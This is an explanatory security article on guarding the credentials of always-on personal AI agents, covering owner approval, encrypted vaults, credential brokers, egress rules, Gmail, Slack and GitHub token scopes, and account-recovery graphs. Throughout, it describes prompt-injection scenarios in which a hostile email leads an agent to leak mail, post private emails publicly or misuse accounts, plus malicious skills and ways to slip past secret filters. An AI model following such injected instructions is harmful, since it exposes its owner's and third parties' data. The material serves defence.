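Owner approval catches some of what remains. Before sending a message, the agent's software could show the owner the recipient, the exact text and the email that supplied it. An owner would probably notice a strange number or a request for money. The approval should cover only that exact message, so nobody can change the text afterwards. It should also come from outside the chat where the order was given, in case that chat's adapter is compromised. McKerchar recommends a confirmation that the agent cannot imitate or reuse, such as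 a passkey, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint or face.

Approving the final message to Maya is safer than approving messages between agents, because no model handles the text after the owner has seen it. In NanoClaw, the owner could put email in one agent group and WhatsApp in another, and turn on a setting, off by default, that holds every message between them until a person approves it. But an approved message then enters the WhatsApp agent's input, where the model could follow an instruction that the owner overlooked.

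Approval adds little when the owner can't know the right answer. If the email gives the wrong restaurant, the message to Maya will look reasonable, and checking it against the email won't reveal the mistake. People also stop reading requests that appear too often. McKerchar suggests approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person about rare, irreversible ones, but a message to a friend is both frequent and irreversible. One workable compromise is for the agent to send messages automatically if they go to a few chosen friends and contain only a date and time, and to ask the owner about any that include free text from an email.

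## Storing credentials in a vault and adding them outside the agent

Asking the owner to approve each message to Maya works only if the agent's software is the only way to send one. A thief who has copied the WhatsApp session file can message Maya from another computer without triggering an approval request. Several projects therefore try to protect the credentials themselves. Many of them advertise a "vault", but they use the word for very different protections.

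Encrypting a credential on disk makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key. Keeping the credential out of the text the model reads stops the model from repeating it in a reply. Keeping it out of every process the agent controls also stops any command or skill the agent runs from reading it. This requires a credential broker, a program outside the agent that adds the real credential to each outgoing request.

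A product can offer one of these without the others. When the agent program Starpod starts, it decrypts everything in its vault into environment variables, named values that every command it runs inherits, so a single command can print them. KeyClaw sits between an AI tool and the model provider. It replaces secrets in the outgoing text with placeholders and restores them in the responses, so keys never reach the model, but the tool on the owner's computer still handles them.

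For the example owner's four failures, the protections work out as follows.

| Failure | Encrypted on disk | Hidden from the model | Held by a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Hostile email | No help, because the running agent has already unlocked the vault | The model can't repeat a key, unless it can read one through a tool | The key can't leak from the agent, but the attacker can still use the account |
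| B. Exploited adapter | No help | No help, because the attacker's code doesn't go through the model | Protects keys that the adapter's process can't reach, but usually not the channel's own token |
| C. Malicious skill | Stops a skill that only copies the file, but not one that can unlock it | No help, for the same reason as in B | Protects keys from a skill in a sandbox, but not from a plugin inside the gateway |
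| D. Stolen files | Works if the thief doesn't also get the key | Keeps keys out of stolen transcripts | Works if the broker's own store is encrypted or on another machine |

Hiding credentials from the model does little to protect them when the agent has a shell. OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* warns that the agent can still read a plaintext credential in any file its tools can open. Hiding credentials is more useful for keeping them out of transcripts. In OpenClaw, the agent can ask for a credential by name, and the owner types it into a masked prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, the value goes directly into the store without entering the conversation.

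### Encryption on disk and the key that unlocks it

OneCLI, the company behind NanoClaw's default broker, encrypts stored credentials with AES-256-GCM, and so does IronClaw, a personal agent from the company NEAR AI. Wirken uses XChaCha20-Poly1305. Both ciphers hide the contents and also reveal any change to them. IronClaw's documentation gives the details. Each secret i has its own key, which the software derives from one master key K and a random 32-byte value sᵢ, known as a salt:

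kᵢ = HKDF(K, sᵢ)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. IronClaw encrypts the secret with kᵢ. It stores the result with the salt and a 16-byte tag, which no longer matches if anyone alters the record. Because the salts differ, two identical passwords look different on disk.

Nobody is likely to break either cipher, so a thief will look for the key. In terms of the blast radius R(f), a failure f exposes secret i from disk only if both parts are within reach:

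recordᵢ ∈ R(f) and K ∈ R(f)

Where the key is stored therefore matters more than which cipher is used. IronClaw's documentation recommends the operating system's keychain, a password store that normally unlocks when the owner logs in. On servers, the key can come from an environment variable instead.

Wirken's README is inconsistent about where the vault's key is kept. gebruder writes that the key comes from the operating system's keychain, but the uninstall instructions say that the default build keeps it in a file in Wirken's data folder, alongside the vault. The instructions also mention a vault passphrase that the owner may have saved in the shell's start-up file. A thief who copied the whole home folder might get the vault, the key and the passphrase.

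OpenClaw's *Secrets* describes the built-in store as an SQLite database whose file permissions let only the owner's user account open it. Those permissions don't protect the database once someone has copied it to another computer. *Secrets* directs people with stricter requirements to an external vault such as 1Password or Bitwarden.

A vault is harder to protect when the agent must always be on. If a rented server restarts overnight after an update and the vault needs a passphrase, the agent stays down until the owner wakes up and types it. To restart unattended, the machine has to contain everything needed to unlock the vault. For example, the set-up command for wardn, a credential vault for coding tools, writes the vault's passphrase into the coding tool's configuration. Malware running under the same user account can then read the passphrase and unlock the vault.

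An external vault still leaves a credential to protect, because the agent needs one to open the vault. A security chip helps somewhat more. If the key never leaves the chip, a copied disk can't be decrypted on another machine, though malware on the running machine can still use the chip to decrypt it. An owner who can tolerate some downtime could type the passphrase after each restart, which protects a laptop that was switched off when stolen. In every case, encryption at rest stops helping once the agent is running and the attacker has the same access as the agent.

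### What malware stole in 2026

In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a security company that tracks information-stealing malware, reported a live infection that had copied a victim's OpenClaw configuration. Its chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf program criminals have used since 2018. The malware had no module for OpenClaw. Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack* explains that it searched the computer for sensitive files and folders containing words such as "token" and "private key", and OpenClaw's folder matched.

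The stolen files included the gateway's access token and the private key that identifies the victim's device. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life*, a thief could use the token to connect to the victim's gateway through an exposed port, or to pose as a legitimate client. SC Media adds that the thief might be able to sign messages as the victim's device.

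A broker would not have removed this danger, because it protects the credentials that the agent uses on other services, not the gateway token, which lets someone give the agent orders. A thief who can reach the gateway with that token doesn't need the Gmail token, because the agent will search the mailbox on request. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own computer, which is a better defence here.

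Hudson Rock expects malware developers to write modules that decrypt and read agents' files, as they already do for Chrome and Telegram. If that happens, a vault whose key is stored in a neighboring folder will give little protection.

Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes ClawHavoc, a campaign of malicious skills that mainly targeted the same kind of file, a plaintext file of credentials in the agent's folder. Researchers first found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, and by February they had found more than 800, about a fifth of the marketplace. Auth0 sells identity services and has an interest in arguing that encryption is not the answer, but the argument holds because encrypting the file does not separate one skill from another if every skill can read the same credentials. Auth0 counted skills and Hudson Rock described a single infection, so neither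 shows how many owners lost credentials.

### One request through a broker

Suppose the example owner runs NanoClaw with OneCLI's Agent Vault and asks for the dentist's last email. The documentation of NanoClaw and OneCLI gives the path of the request:

1. The mail tool in the agent's container looks for its login file and finds one whose token reads "onecli-managed". The file is there because some tools refuse to start without a credential.
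2. The tool sends a request to Gmail with this placeholder. NanoClaw has configured the container to send web traffic through the broker, which decrypts the request. An access token tells the broker which agent sent it.
3. The broker compares the request with its rules and with what the owner has granted this agent. It refuses a forbidden request before decrypting any credential, and it can hold a sensitive one until a person approves it.
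4. If the request may go ahead, the broker finds the credential that matches the agent, the host and the path. It decrypts the credential and puts it in place of the placeholder.
5. Google receives an ordinary request with a valid token, and its reply returns to the agent through the broker.

OneCLI passes the service's reply back unchanged. Some services repeat parts of a request in their replies, for instance in an error message, so a reply could contain the real token. OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge the same problem in their own broker.

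IronClaw scans replies before the tool receives them. Its filter blocks text that has the format of an OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, GitHub or Stripe key, and blanks out bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use. It only logs a warning for a 64-character hexadecimal string, which is sensible because a file hash can look the same. The filter also scans outgoing requests, in case the agent has picked up a key somewhere else.

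Such filters depend on recognising a pattern. The small broker clawbox also looks for known secrets in URL-encoded and base64 form. An attacker who found a service that returned the key backwards or a few characters at a time would probably get past both filters. Neither filter is designed to recognise a private letter, which has no fixed format.

There is little published testing. guanlan (2026), in *ClawShell, Process-Level Isolation for OpenClaw Credentials*, reports an informal experiment in which the developers of the ClawShell broker used prompt injection to extract session tokens and API credentials from a standard OpenClaw setup within two minutes. The post gives no result for the same attack with ClawShell installed. That gap matters less for a broker than for a filter. A process that never receives a key cannot leak it, so the remaining questions are whether the broker has bugs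 or can be bypassed. A filter will always miss something, and only measurement could show how much.

A broker also concentrates the risk. In *What a Credential Vault Can and Can't Do for AI Agent Security*, Jonathan Fishner of OneCLI writes that an attacker with administrator rights on the broker's machine can read credentials from the broker's memory as it uses them. To decrypt web traffic, the broker also needs the key to a certificate authority that the agent's software trusts for any website. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, which describes a broker for Hermes Agent, warns that the broker's protection fails if someone steals that key or redirects traffic to a false broker. OpenClaw limits this exposure by creating a new certificate authority each time the gateway starts and deleting it at shutdown.

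### How four projects divide the work

| Project | Where the credentials are | What the agent's side holds | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirken | Encrypted vault on the host | Nothing for tool servers, but probably the model provider's key | Each tool server's own credential |
| NanoClaw with OneCLI | Encrypted vault, on the host or another machine | Placeholders | Channel tokens, in a configuration file on the host |
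| IronClaw | Encrypted database | Nothing inside a tool | Everything, if the host program fails |
| OpenClaw | Database protected by file permissions, or an external vault | Encrypted placeholders on supported paths | Real values in the gateway's memory |

Wirken keeps the credentials for services such as Gmail in its separate tool-server proxy. The agent calls a function such as "search mail" on a tool server, so a hijacked agent can use those credentials only through the functions the server offers. Each server runs in its own process, and the vault releases secrets to it by name, so a GitHub server cannot read the Slack token. But each server receives its own real credential, so a malicious GitHub server could copy the GitHub token and send it anywhere.

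NanoClaw's broker, OneCLI, keeps real keys out of the container. Cohen (2026) recounts in *NanoClaw Adopts OneCLI Agent Vault* that NanoClaw used to run its own proxy, which held every secret in memory. OneCLI decrypts a credential only when a request needs it. The owner grants credentials to each agent group separately, so a Slack group without the Gmail grant can't get the broker to attach the Gmail token.

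The Telegram bot token stays in NanoClaw's configuration file because the channel adapters run in the host program. The same file holds the host program's key to the vault's interface. In Failure D, the thief would get both the token and the key, and anyone with the key who could also reach the vault might be able to use it. Putting the vault on another machine at least keeps the stored Gmail and GitHub credentials off a stolen laptop.

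If the owner has not connected a service yet, the broker returns a link for connecting it, which the agent passes on to the owner. A hijacked agent could send a link to a fake login page instead, so opening OneCLI's dashboard directly is safer.

IronClaw runs each tool as WebAssembly, a form of program that can reach only the functions its host provides. A tool has no direct network connection and must make web requests through the host. The host first checks that the destination is on the tool's list of allowed destinations and that the tool may use the secret, then decrypts the secret and makes the request. This separates tools from one another more finely than a single container does.

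NEAR AI also runs IronClaw on its cloud inside trusted execution environments, areas of memory that the processor encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read them. The hardware can issue a signed statement of which program is running. NEAR AI writes that it therefore cannot inspect a customer's agent. For someone renting a server, this addresses the concern that the hosting company could read the disk.

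The hardware does nothing about Failure A. It can confirm that the genuine IronClaw program is running without detecting that the program's latest order came from a hostile email. NEAR AI's launch announcement describes prompt injection and credential theft as "mitigated by design", which is fair for credential theft but not for prompt injection.

OpenClaw has two credential mechanisms that are easy to confuse. One is for model providers' keys. The gateway replaces a secret reference in the configuration with a placeholder and swaps in the real key just before the request leaves. Only the placeholder appears in logs and error messages or reaches most of the program. The real key is still in the gateway process's memory, so an exploited adapter, which runs in the same process, could find it. OpenClaw's maintainers state that this mechanism is not process isolation.

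The newer mechanism, which is off by default, is a broker for the agent's commands. A command receives an encrypted placeholder, and the broker replaces it with the real secret only in requests to the exact hosts that the owner has listed for that secret. A secret with no listed host is never sent. Exact matching is a good choice because a pattern could cover a hosting company's whole domain, and an attacker could then rent an address there and receive the real key. OneCLI and IronClaw accept patterns as well as exact hosts.

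The drawback is that this broker serves only unsandboxed commands on the gateway's machine. These commands run as the gateway's user, so they can open the gateway's files, including the store. OpenClaw's maintainers say that restricting file access is the sandbox's job, but sandboxed commands get no placeholders, so an owner who turns on the sandbox gives up the broker for those commands. The broker currently protects mainly against a key ending up in a log, a transcript or a request to the wrong address, and much less against a determined attacker who can run commands.

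### Using an account without holding its key

A broker attaches the owner's Gmail token to any request its rules allow, including one prompted by a hostile email. Fishner writes that "OneCLI prevents credential theft, not credential misuse." If the owner gives an agent access to the payment company Stripe and the model invents a charge, the charge goes through.

The broker still helps, because an attacker who loses control of the agent also loses access to the account, and the broker logs every request. The owner can also cut off one agent without replacing any passwords. But an attacker can forward a mailbox's contents in one night, so the rules that the broker applies to each request matter at least as much as the vault.

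The most useful rules restrict what the agent can do at a destination. OneCLI can limit a grant to an app's reading functions, so an agent can search Gmail but not send or delete messages, even if the token allows it. Its rules can also specify a path and a method, as OpenShell's can. OneCLI's full rule system, which applies across all of a customer's projects, comes only with its Cloud and Enterprise editions. The free edition includes grants for each agent and function, which cover most of what the example owner needs.

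Rules about the content of a request are harder to write. To limit who receives the agent's emails, the broker has to decode Gmail's message format. OneCLI can check whether the body of a request contains a given piece of text, but Gmail's interface accepts a message as one long encoded string, so a search for Maya's address would not find it.

A rate limit caps the damage over time. If the broker allows r requests in each window of length w, an attacker who controls the agent for a time T can make at most

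N = r × (⌈T/w⌉ + 1)

requests, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and the extra 1 allows for starting in the middle of a window. At 20 an hour, that is 180 over an eight-hour night. This would stop an attacker from sending spam to thousands of people. It does less against deletion, because a single Gmail request can delete many messages, and it does nothing about one email with the owner's tax return attached. OneCLI also counts requests separately for each agent, so an attacker who controls two agents gets twice the allowance.

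For rare and serious actions, the broker can require the owner's approval each time. OneCLI holds the connection open for up to five minutes while it waits for an answer and then refuses the request, which is the right outcome if the owner is asleep. In NanoClaw, the request arrives in a private chat as a card with two buttons. If the broker can interpret requests to the service, the card describes the action in labelled fields. Otherwise, it shows only the method, host and path, so the owner might see that the agent is trying to send an email but not to whom. The owner can't judge a request from that information, so the safe answer is to reject it.

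The cards also pass through NanoClaw's host program, which contains the channel adapters. In Failure B, an attacker who has taken over that program could probably approve the requests without the owner seeing them.

Short-lived tokens help when the agent has to hold a real credential, because a stolen copy stops working when the token expires. For example, when NanoClaw downloads its hardened software image, a helper program exchanges the owner's account token for a password that it creates for that download only. OpenClaw gives each command its own random password for the broker and cancels it when the command ends.

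The expiry has to be enforced by the service that accepts the token.

IronClaw can set an expiry date on a secret in its vault, after which tools can no longer use the secret. This date doesn't affect GitHub, which will still accept a copied token until the token itself expires or the owner revokes it.

Replacing a credential can fail in a similar way if a program keeps the old one in memory. Vulners' *GHSA-Q8FF-7FFM-M3R9 OpenClaw's Webhooks SecretRef route secret remains valid after rotation/reload* describes a flaw in OpenClaw's webhooks, the addresses to which other services send notices. After the owner changed a webhook's secret and reloaded the settings, the gateway could still accept the old secret. OpenClaw's broker deliberately lets a background command keep the secrets it started with until it exits. An owner who suspects such a command has to stop it as well as change the credential.

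### Where the data can still go

Even a read-only Gmail grant lets a hijacked agent read the whole mailbox and send the contents to any address it can reach. Preventing this requires egress control (rules on which outside addresses a program may contact) as well as protection for the key. OpenClaw's documentation states, "Destination binding protects secrets, not traffic." The OpenClaw broker has an optional list of permitted hosts for other traffic. Without that list, a command can send the owner's mail to any website as long as the request contains no placeholder.

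The list also works only if the program uses the broker. OpenClaw sets environment variables that direct commands to the broker, but a malicious program can ignore them and connect directly. The Gmail key stays safe because the program has only a placeholder, but the program can still leak the emails. Something outside the program has to block direct connections. NanoClaw can optionally put its containers on an internal network where the broker is the only way out. On an ordinary computer without containers, Fishner recommends firewall rules.

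A program can sometimes get around a check on the destination's name. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* notes that its network filter checks only the name a program announces when it opens an encrypted connection. On a content delivery network, a program can announce a permitted name and then request another customer's site. A broker can compare the two names only if it decrypts the request.

A permitted name can also lead to an unexpected machine, because whoever controls the name chooses the numeric address it points to. An attacker could point it at the owner's home router. OpenClaw's *Network proxy* describes how to send traffic through a proxy that checks the numeric address when a connection is made, but the owner has to supply and run that proxy.

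None of these checks stops the agent from leaking data through a permitted service. Suppose the example owner allows api.github.com so that the agent can work on source code. An attacker could hide an instruction telling the agent to paste private emails into a comment on a public project. The request would pass the checks because the destination is on the list, the token is valid, and the request looks like ordinary work.

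The attacker can also give the agent a token for the attacker's own account and have it upload the emails there. OpenClaw's broker replaces only its own placeholders, so it would let this request through to a permitted host. OneCLI's broker rewrites the login header for a service it manages, so it would replace the attacker's token with the owner's, and the upload would probably fail. OneCLI's broker would not stop the public comment, because the owner's account is allowed to write one. To prevent the comment, the owner has to block writing on GitHub or read each comment before approving it.

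## What each account credential permits and what it costs to replace

If the example owner's GitHub token had no permission to write comments, GitHub would reject a hijacked agent's attempt to post private emails in one, even if the credential broker let the request through. Most services offer similar limits, but they differ in how narrowly the owner can restrict a credential's access, how the owner cancels that access, and what keeps working afterwards.

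### Tokens issued to a program

Anyone with the model provider's API key can run the provider's models at the owner's expense and, with some providers, open files the owner uploaded through the same account. The key gives no access to the conversations on the owner's machine. The owner can usually create a separate key for the agent, and several providers let customers cap its spending. Deleting the key on the provider's website stops a thief from using it, but the owner may still have to pay for the thief's earlier use.

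Telegram warns that everyone who has a bot's token has full control over the bot. A thief could read what the owner writes to the bot and answer in its name, for instance to ask for a password. According to Telegram's *Bots FAQ*, a bot collects waiting messages from Telegram's servers, which stop offering a message once a program has confirmed it. A thief could therefore keep the owner's orders from the agent by confirming them first. But the thief couldn't forge orders from the owner, because Telegram's servers attach the sender's identity to each message. A stolen token is less dangerous than an exploited channel adapter, because an attacker who has taken over the adapter can forge those orders.

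A Telegram bot token doesn't give access to the owner's personal chats. In groups, a bot normally receives only commands and replies meant for it, unless it is an administrator or the owner has turned this privacy mode off. To replace a stolen token, the owner requests a new one from BotFather, Telegram's tool for managing bots, and should then check that the old one has stopped working. To get help with personal chats, an owner can connect a bot to their account. The owner chooses which chats the bot can access and whether it may reply, and it can reply only in private chats that have received a message in the past 24 hours.

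On Slack, what an agent can do depends most on the kind of token it holds. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) describes a bot token as the app's own identity, so the app posts under its own name and follows the channels to which someone has added it. A user token lets the app act as a particular person, post under that person's name and reach the conversations that person can see. Scopes, the list of permitted actions, also limit both kinds of token, and according to Slack's *Scopes*, an app has no access until someone grants it some. The example owner's agent needs only a bot token with a few scopes to follow two work channels and post in them.

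Anyone who holds a Slack token can cancel it, since Slack's *auth.revoke method* requires no further permission. With the optional setting described in Slack's *Using token rotation*, an access token expires after 12 hours and the app uses a second token, the refresh token, to get the next one. A thief who copied both tokens could also renew the access. But each refresh token works only once, according to Slack's *Tokens*, so after the thief used it the owner's agent would fail to renew, which would give the owner some warning. Closing the owner's Slack account does not remove the agent, because a bot token stays active after the person who installed the app has left.

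GitHub offers finer control over permissions than the other services. Its older "classic" tokens have broad permissions, but GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes fine-grained tokens that allow only chosen actions on chosen projects belonging to one owner. A hijacked agent with such a token couldn't write to a stranger's public project, but it could still publish private text in one of the owner's public projects if the token allowed writing there.

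GitHub also accepts reports of leaked tokens from anyone who has the token's text, and revokes the token without asking who they are. It revokes tokens that appear in public code or go unused for a year. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* says that nobody can restore a revoked token, so the owner has to create a new one, which takes a few minutes. If the agent works on an organisation's projects and an administrator there revokes its fine-grained token, GitHub says that any SSH keys created with that token still work. These keys are separate credentials for uploading and downloading code, so a thief who used the token to create one could keep using it after the token was revoked.

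### Choosing a Gmail permission

Google divides access to Gmail into more than a dozen permissions. Five of them cover most of what an agent might need:

| Permission | What the agent can do | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | See senders, subjects and labels, but not the text of messages | Learn who writes to the owner and when |
| `gmail.send` | Send mail without reading any | Write to anyone in the owner's name |
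| `gmail.readonly` | Read all messages and settings | Copy the whole mailbox |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, write, send and sort mail | Do all of the above and move mail to the trash |
| `https://mail.google.com/` | Do everything, including immediate permanent deletion | Erase the mailbox |

Google recommends the last permission only for programs that must delete mail without going through the trash, which a personal agent has little need to do. If an agent with `gmail.modify` starts clearing the inbox by mistake, as Summer Yue's did, the owner can still recover the messages.

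None of Gmail's permissions limits an always-on agent to mail from one sender or in one folder. To find the dentist's last email, the agent needs permission to read every email the owner has kept. An owner who wants a narrower limit has to set it outside Gmail, with a broker's rules or by forwarding selected mail to another mailbox.

The owner cancels the grant on the Google account page that lists connected apps. Changing the password also cancels tokens for reading mail, but Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* lists exceptions. Programs built on Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its own services, keep their access even if they read mail. So do programs that use an app password, a separate password Google generates for a single mail program. A mail connection already open can last until its current token expires, usually within an hour.

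Changes to the mailbox's settings also remain after the owner removes the agent, because they belong to the mailbox. For example, an attacker with a further permission, `gmail.settings.basic`, could create a filter that hides security warnings from the owner. Someone recovering from Failure A therefore needs to check the filters, forwarding addresses and app passwords as well as the list of connected apps.

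### Logins that act as the owner

WhatsApp and Signal let the owner link a second device to a personal account, but neither offers a read-only link. A thief with the session file can read the chats the device has received and send messages that contacts can't distinguish from the owner's. The owner can end this access in a minute by unlinking the device on the phone. Deleting the agent from the laptop doesn't unlink it, and gebruder reminds people uninstalling Wirken to unlink Signal on the phone. For WhatsApp, the narrower alternative is a business account with its own number, connected through an official interface, which gives the agent no access to the owner's personal chats.

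Apple issues no token for iMessage. An agent reaches it through a Mac that is signed in to an Apple account, often using BlueBubbles, a program that passes the Mac's messages to other software. Whoever controls the Mac can read and send the account's messages and open anything else the account syncs there. Giving the agent its own Apple account limits this access the most. To cut off a compromised Mac, the owner removes it from the account's list of devices and changes the password. An address registered in BlueBubbles for receiving new messages stays registered until the owner deletes it, as gebruder also notes.

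A browser cookie gives the broadest access of these credentials and is the easiest to forget. After a login, the website gives the browser a cookie so that the person doesn't have to log in again for every page. A thief who copies the cookie gets past both the password and the second factor. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists hijacked browser sessions among the attacks on the agent. The website has no way to give the agent's browser less access than the owner's, although it may ask for the password again before a serious change. An owner can limit the damage by giving the agent a browser profile that is logged in to only the sites it needs.

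To cancel a stolen cookie, the owner has to find the setting that signs the account out on all devices, which not every site has. Changing the password ends the other sessions on many sites but not all.

### How long replacement takes

In the blast radius formula, c(v) is the difficulty of replacing an asset v. The table below gives rough values for the example owner, in hours assumed for illustration. They include only the owner's own work and exclude the time spent finding out what happened.

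| How long it takes | What the owner replaces | Assumed work | Assumed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Model API key and Telegram bot token | 15 minutes each | 0.5 |
| Minutes | Slack token, GitHub token and Gmail grant | 30 minutes each, including a look at the settings | 1.5 |
| Hours | WhatsApp linked device | Unlink it, link it again, check what it sent | 1 |
| Hours | Passwords saved in the laptop's browser | 30 accounts at 6 minutes each | 3 |
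| Weeks | Phone number | 40 accounts at 12 minutes each, and 6 hours telling people | 14 |
| Weeks | Main email address | 120 accounts at 12 minutes each, and 6 hours telling people | 30 |
| Practically never | National identity number, voice, old messages | No replacement exists, or only in rare cases | n/a |

On these assumptions, replacing all six of the agent's account credentials takes three hours, while replacing the main email address takes thirty hours. Replacing an email address or phone number is also spread over weeks, because some services impose waiting periods and the owner will keep remembering accounts that still use the old one. Different assumptions would change these figures, but the main email address would still take longer to replace unless the owner had very few online accounts.

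The agent holds none of the items in the two "weeks" rows as a credential, but the owner can still lose both through the agent. For example, an attacker could use the mailbox to take over other accounts, and the provider could then close the mailbox.

### Tracing how one account opens another

Many websites let people reset a forgotten password by email. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), a study of account recovery after users lose a second login factor, points out that this effectively lowers the account's security to that of the mailbox's password. When a site sends codes by text message, the account's security similarly depends on the phone number.

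Sven Hammann and others developed a way to trace these connections in *User Account Access Graphs* (2019). Each account, device and credential is a vertex, and an arrow from u to v means that u helps to open v. Every arrow has a colour. Formally, the graph is

G = (V, E, C), with E ⊆ V × V × C

where V is the set of vertices, C the set of colours and E the set of coloured arrows. Arrows of the same colour leading into v are all needed together, like a password and a code. Arrows of different colours are alternatives. The simpler reachability graph used for the blast radius treats every arrow as sufficient, so it can't represent a login that needs two things at once.

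Suppose the example owner's accounts use the following credentials. P is the Gmail password, A is an authenticator app on the owner's phone, S is the ability to receive text messages at the owner's number, T is the agent's read-only Gmail token, G is the GitHub password, and N is a WhatsApp PIN. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

- Gmail = (P ∧ A) ∨ S, because the owner has turned on recovery by text message.
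- Inbox = Gmail ∨ T, where "Inbox" means being able to read the mail.
- Slack = Inbox, because Slack emails a sign-in code.
- GitHub = A ∧ (G ∨ Inbox), because the password can be reset by email but the app is always required.
- WhatsApp = S ∧ (N ∨ Inbox), because the owner can reset the PIN by email.

A thief who has only T can read the inbox and therefore sign in to Slack, but can't get into GitHub without the authenticator app or WhatsApp without the text message. A thief who has only S can get into Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp without a password, but not GitHub. The text message is enough to sign in to Gmail and read the inbox. The inbox is then enough to sign in to Slack, and the text message and inbox together are enough for WhatsApp.

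"Read-only" is therefore a misleading name for the Gmail grant. It prevents the agent from changing the mailbox, but a thief who reads a sign-in code there can use it to make changes in another account. The thief can't delete the email containing the code, so it remains as evidence. The narrower `gmail.metadata` permission withholds the text of messages but shows subject lines, where some services put the code.

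The graph also shows which repairs are worth making. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) scores each vertex by how hard it is to reach. If an attacker needs several things together, the hardest determines the score, so the score is their maximum. If any one will do, the score is their minimum. Let passwords, the PIN and the agent's token score 1, text messages 2 and the authenticator app 3. The token gets a low score because a single hostile email may be enough to misuse it. Then:

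Gmail = min(max(1, 3), 2) = 2

Inbox = min(2, 1) = 1

GitHub = max(3, min(1, 1)) = 3

Gmail scores only 2 despite the authenticator app, because text-message recovery can bypass it. If the owner turns that recovery off, Gmail rises to 3, but the inbox and Slack remain at 1 for as long as the agent can read the mail. Even the best second factor available for Gmail may give the owner much less protection after they connect an agent.

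The owner should secure the phone number first, then Gmail, then the accounts that depend on them. Changing the Slack login does no good while a thief can still read the inbox, because the next sign-in code will arrive there. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues) extends the graphs to cover such sequences, in which owners and attackers add and remove ways into an account over time.

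Real setups are messier than the example owner's. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, drew graphs of 20 people's setups and interviewed them. They looked for "backdoors", meaning recovery methods that let in an attacker whom the normal login would have stopped, such as text-message recovery on the example owner's Gmail. All but two of the participants used text messages as a second factor or for recovery, and almost half let text messages appear on a locked phone. A device was the most important vertex in 14 of the setups. In six, it was the computer alone, which is a reason not to let an agent run commands there. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 25.5 who mostly had some interest in IT, so the exact proportions may not apply to other people. If anything, owners with less interest in IT will have more backdoors.

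### Losing a phone number or changing a Gmail address

In a SIM swap, an attacker takes over a phone number without touching the phone, by persuading the phone company to move the number to a new SIM card. *Security policy audits* (2022) reports that researchers tried this 50 times with American carriers and succeeded 39 times, including all 30 attempts at AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. Carriers may have improved their checks since then. *Session* (2020) criticises WhatsApp and Signal for tying accounts to phone numbers, which exposes them to this attack. The paper describes a competing messenger that doesn't use phone numbers, but the weakness is real.

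Giving up a number creates another risk, because phone companies reassign old numbers to new customers. About 35 million US numbers are disconnected each year. Princeton University researchers examined 259 numbers that two carriers were offering to new subscribers in 2021 and found that 171 were still linked to an account at Amazon, AOL, Facebook, Google, PayPal or Yahoo. A new subscriber could try to reset the account's password by text message. For 100 of the numbers, the previous owner's login details had also appeared in a data leak, so someone might get in with the leaked password and a texted code. The researchers counted accounts that looked vulnerable but did not break into them.

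An owner who changes numbers therefore has to remove the old one from every account before giving it up. The researchers single out people who change numbers to escape an abusive partner, since the partner can wait for the old number to become available and claim it. Losing a number can also lock its owner out of their accounts. One of Hammann and colleagues' participants moved to another country, could no longer receive text messages at the old number, and lost access to both email accounts for 30 days.

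Google, by contrast, never gives an old Gmail address to someone else. Until recently, it didn't let people change their Gmail address. 9to5Google (2026) reports that the option became widely available in the United States on 31 March 2026. Google allows a new address once every 12 months and three times in total. The old address stays attached to the account, mail sent to it still arrives, and the owner can sign in with either. Removing the old address requires deleting the entire account, and after that not even the owner can use the address again.

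These rules make it much easier to change an address, but they do little for someone whose mailbox has been compromised. Changing the address does not remove the attacker's access, and hostile mail sent to the old address still reaches the agent. The change also does not update the address held by other websites. Google warns that some may not recognise the new one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

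In most incidents, the owner can keep the same email address after removing the attacker and repairing the settings, because the address was never a secret. The thirty hours apply when the owner loses the account permanently. Moving 120 logins is then especially slow, because many websites will send the confirmation to the mailbox that the owner can no longer open. If the address is on a domain the owner has registered, the owner can move it to another mail provider, which avoids part of this problem. The account at the domain registrar then needs the same protection as the mailbox.

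### What replacement cannot undo

Replacing a credential only ends future access. Suppose a thief copies the example owner's mailbox at 2 a.m. and the owner cancels the token at 8 a.m. The thief can no longer read new mail but still has the 2 a.m. copy. The owner can't recall the emails the thief sent in the meantime, and Maya may be wary of the next message even if it is genuine.

Old messages may be more damaging than the tokens stolen with them. Meller (2026), in *It's incredible. It's terrifying. It's OpenClaw*, argues that a thief who has both the tokens and the agent's memory file knows how the owner writes, who they work with and what they care about, all of which a convincing impersonation requires. Meller writes for 1Password, which sells a password manager, but the argument also counts against relying on one, since the memory file is not a password. The messages also contain the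 secrets of other people, who never agreed to let an agent read them.

A mailbox that goes back ten years probably also contains a tax form or a passport scan. The owner can replace a passport, with some trouble, but usually can't replace a national identity number. The United States, for example, issues a new Social Security number only in a few situations and keeps the old one on record. Biometric data presents a similar problem. An agent is unlikely to hold the fingerprint that unlocks a phone, because it normally stays inside the phone's security chip, but voice notes are more exposed. Software can imitate a voice from a short recording, and the owner can't get a new voice. The owner can reduce these losses only in advance, by deleting the scans and old chats or keeping them where the agent can't reach them.

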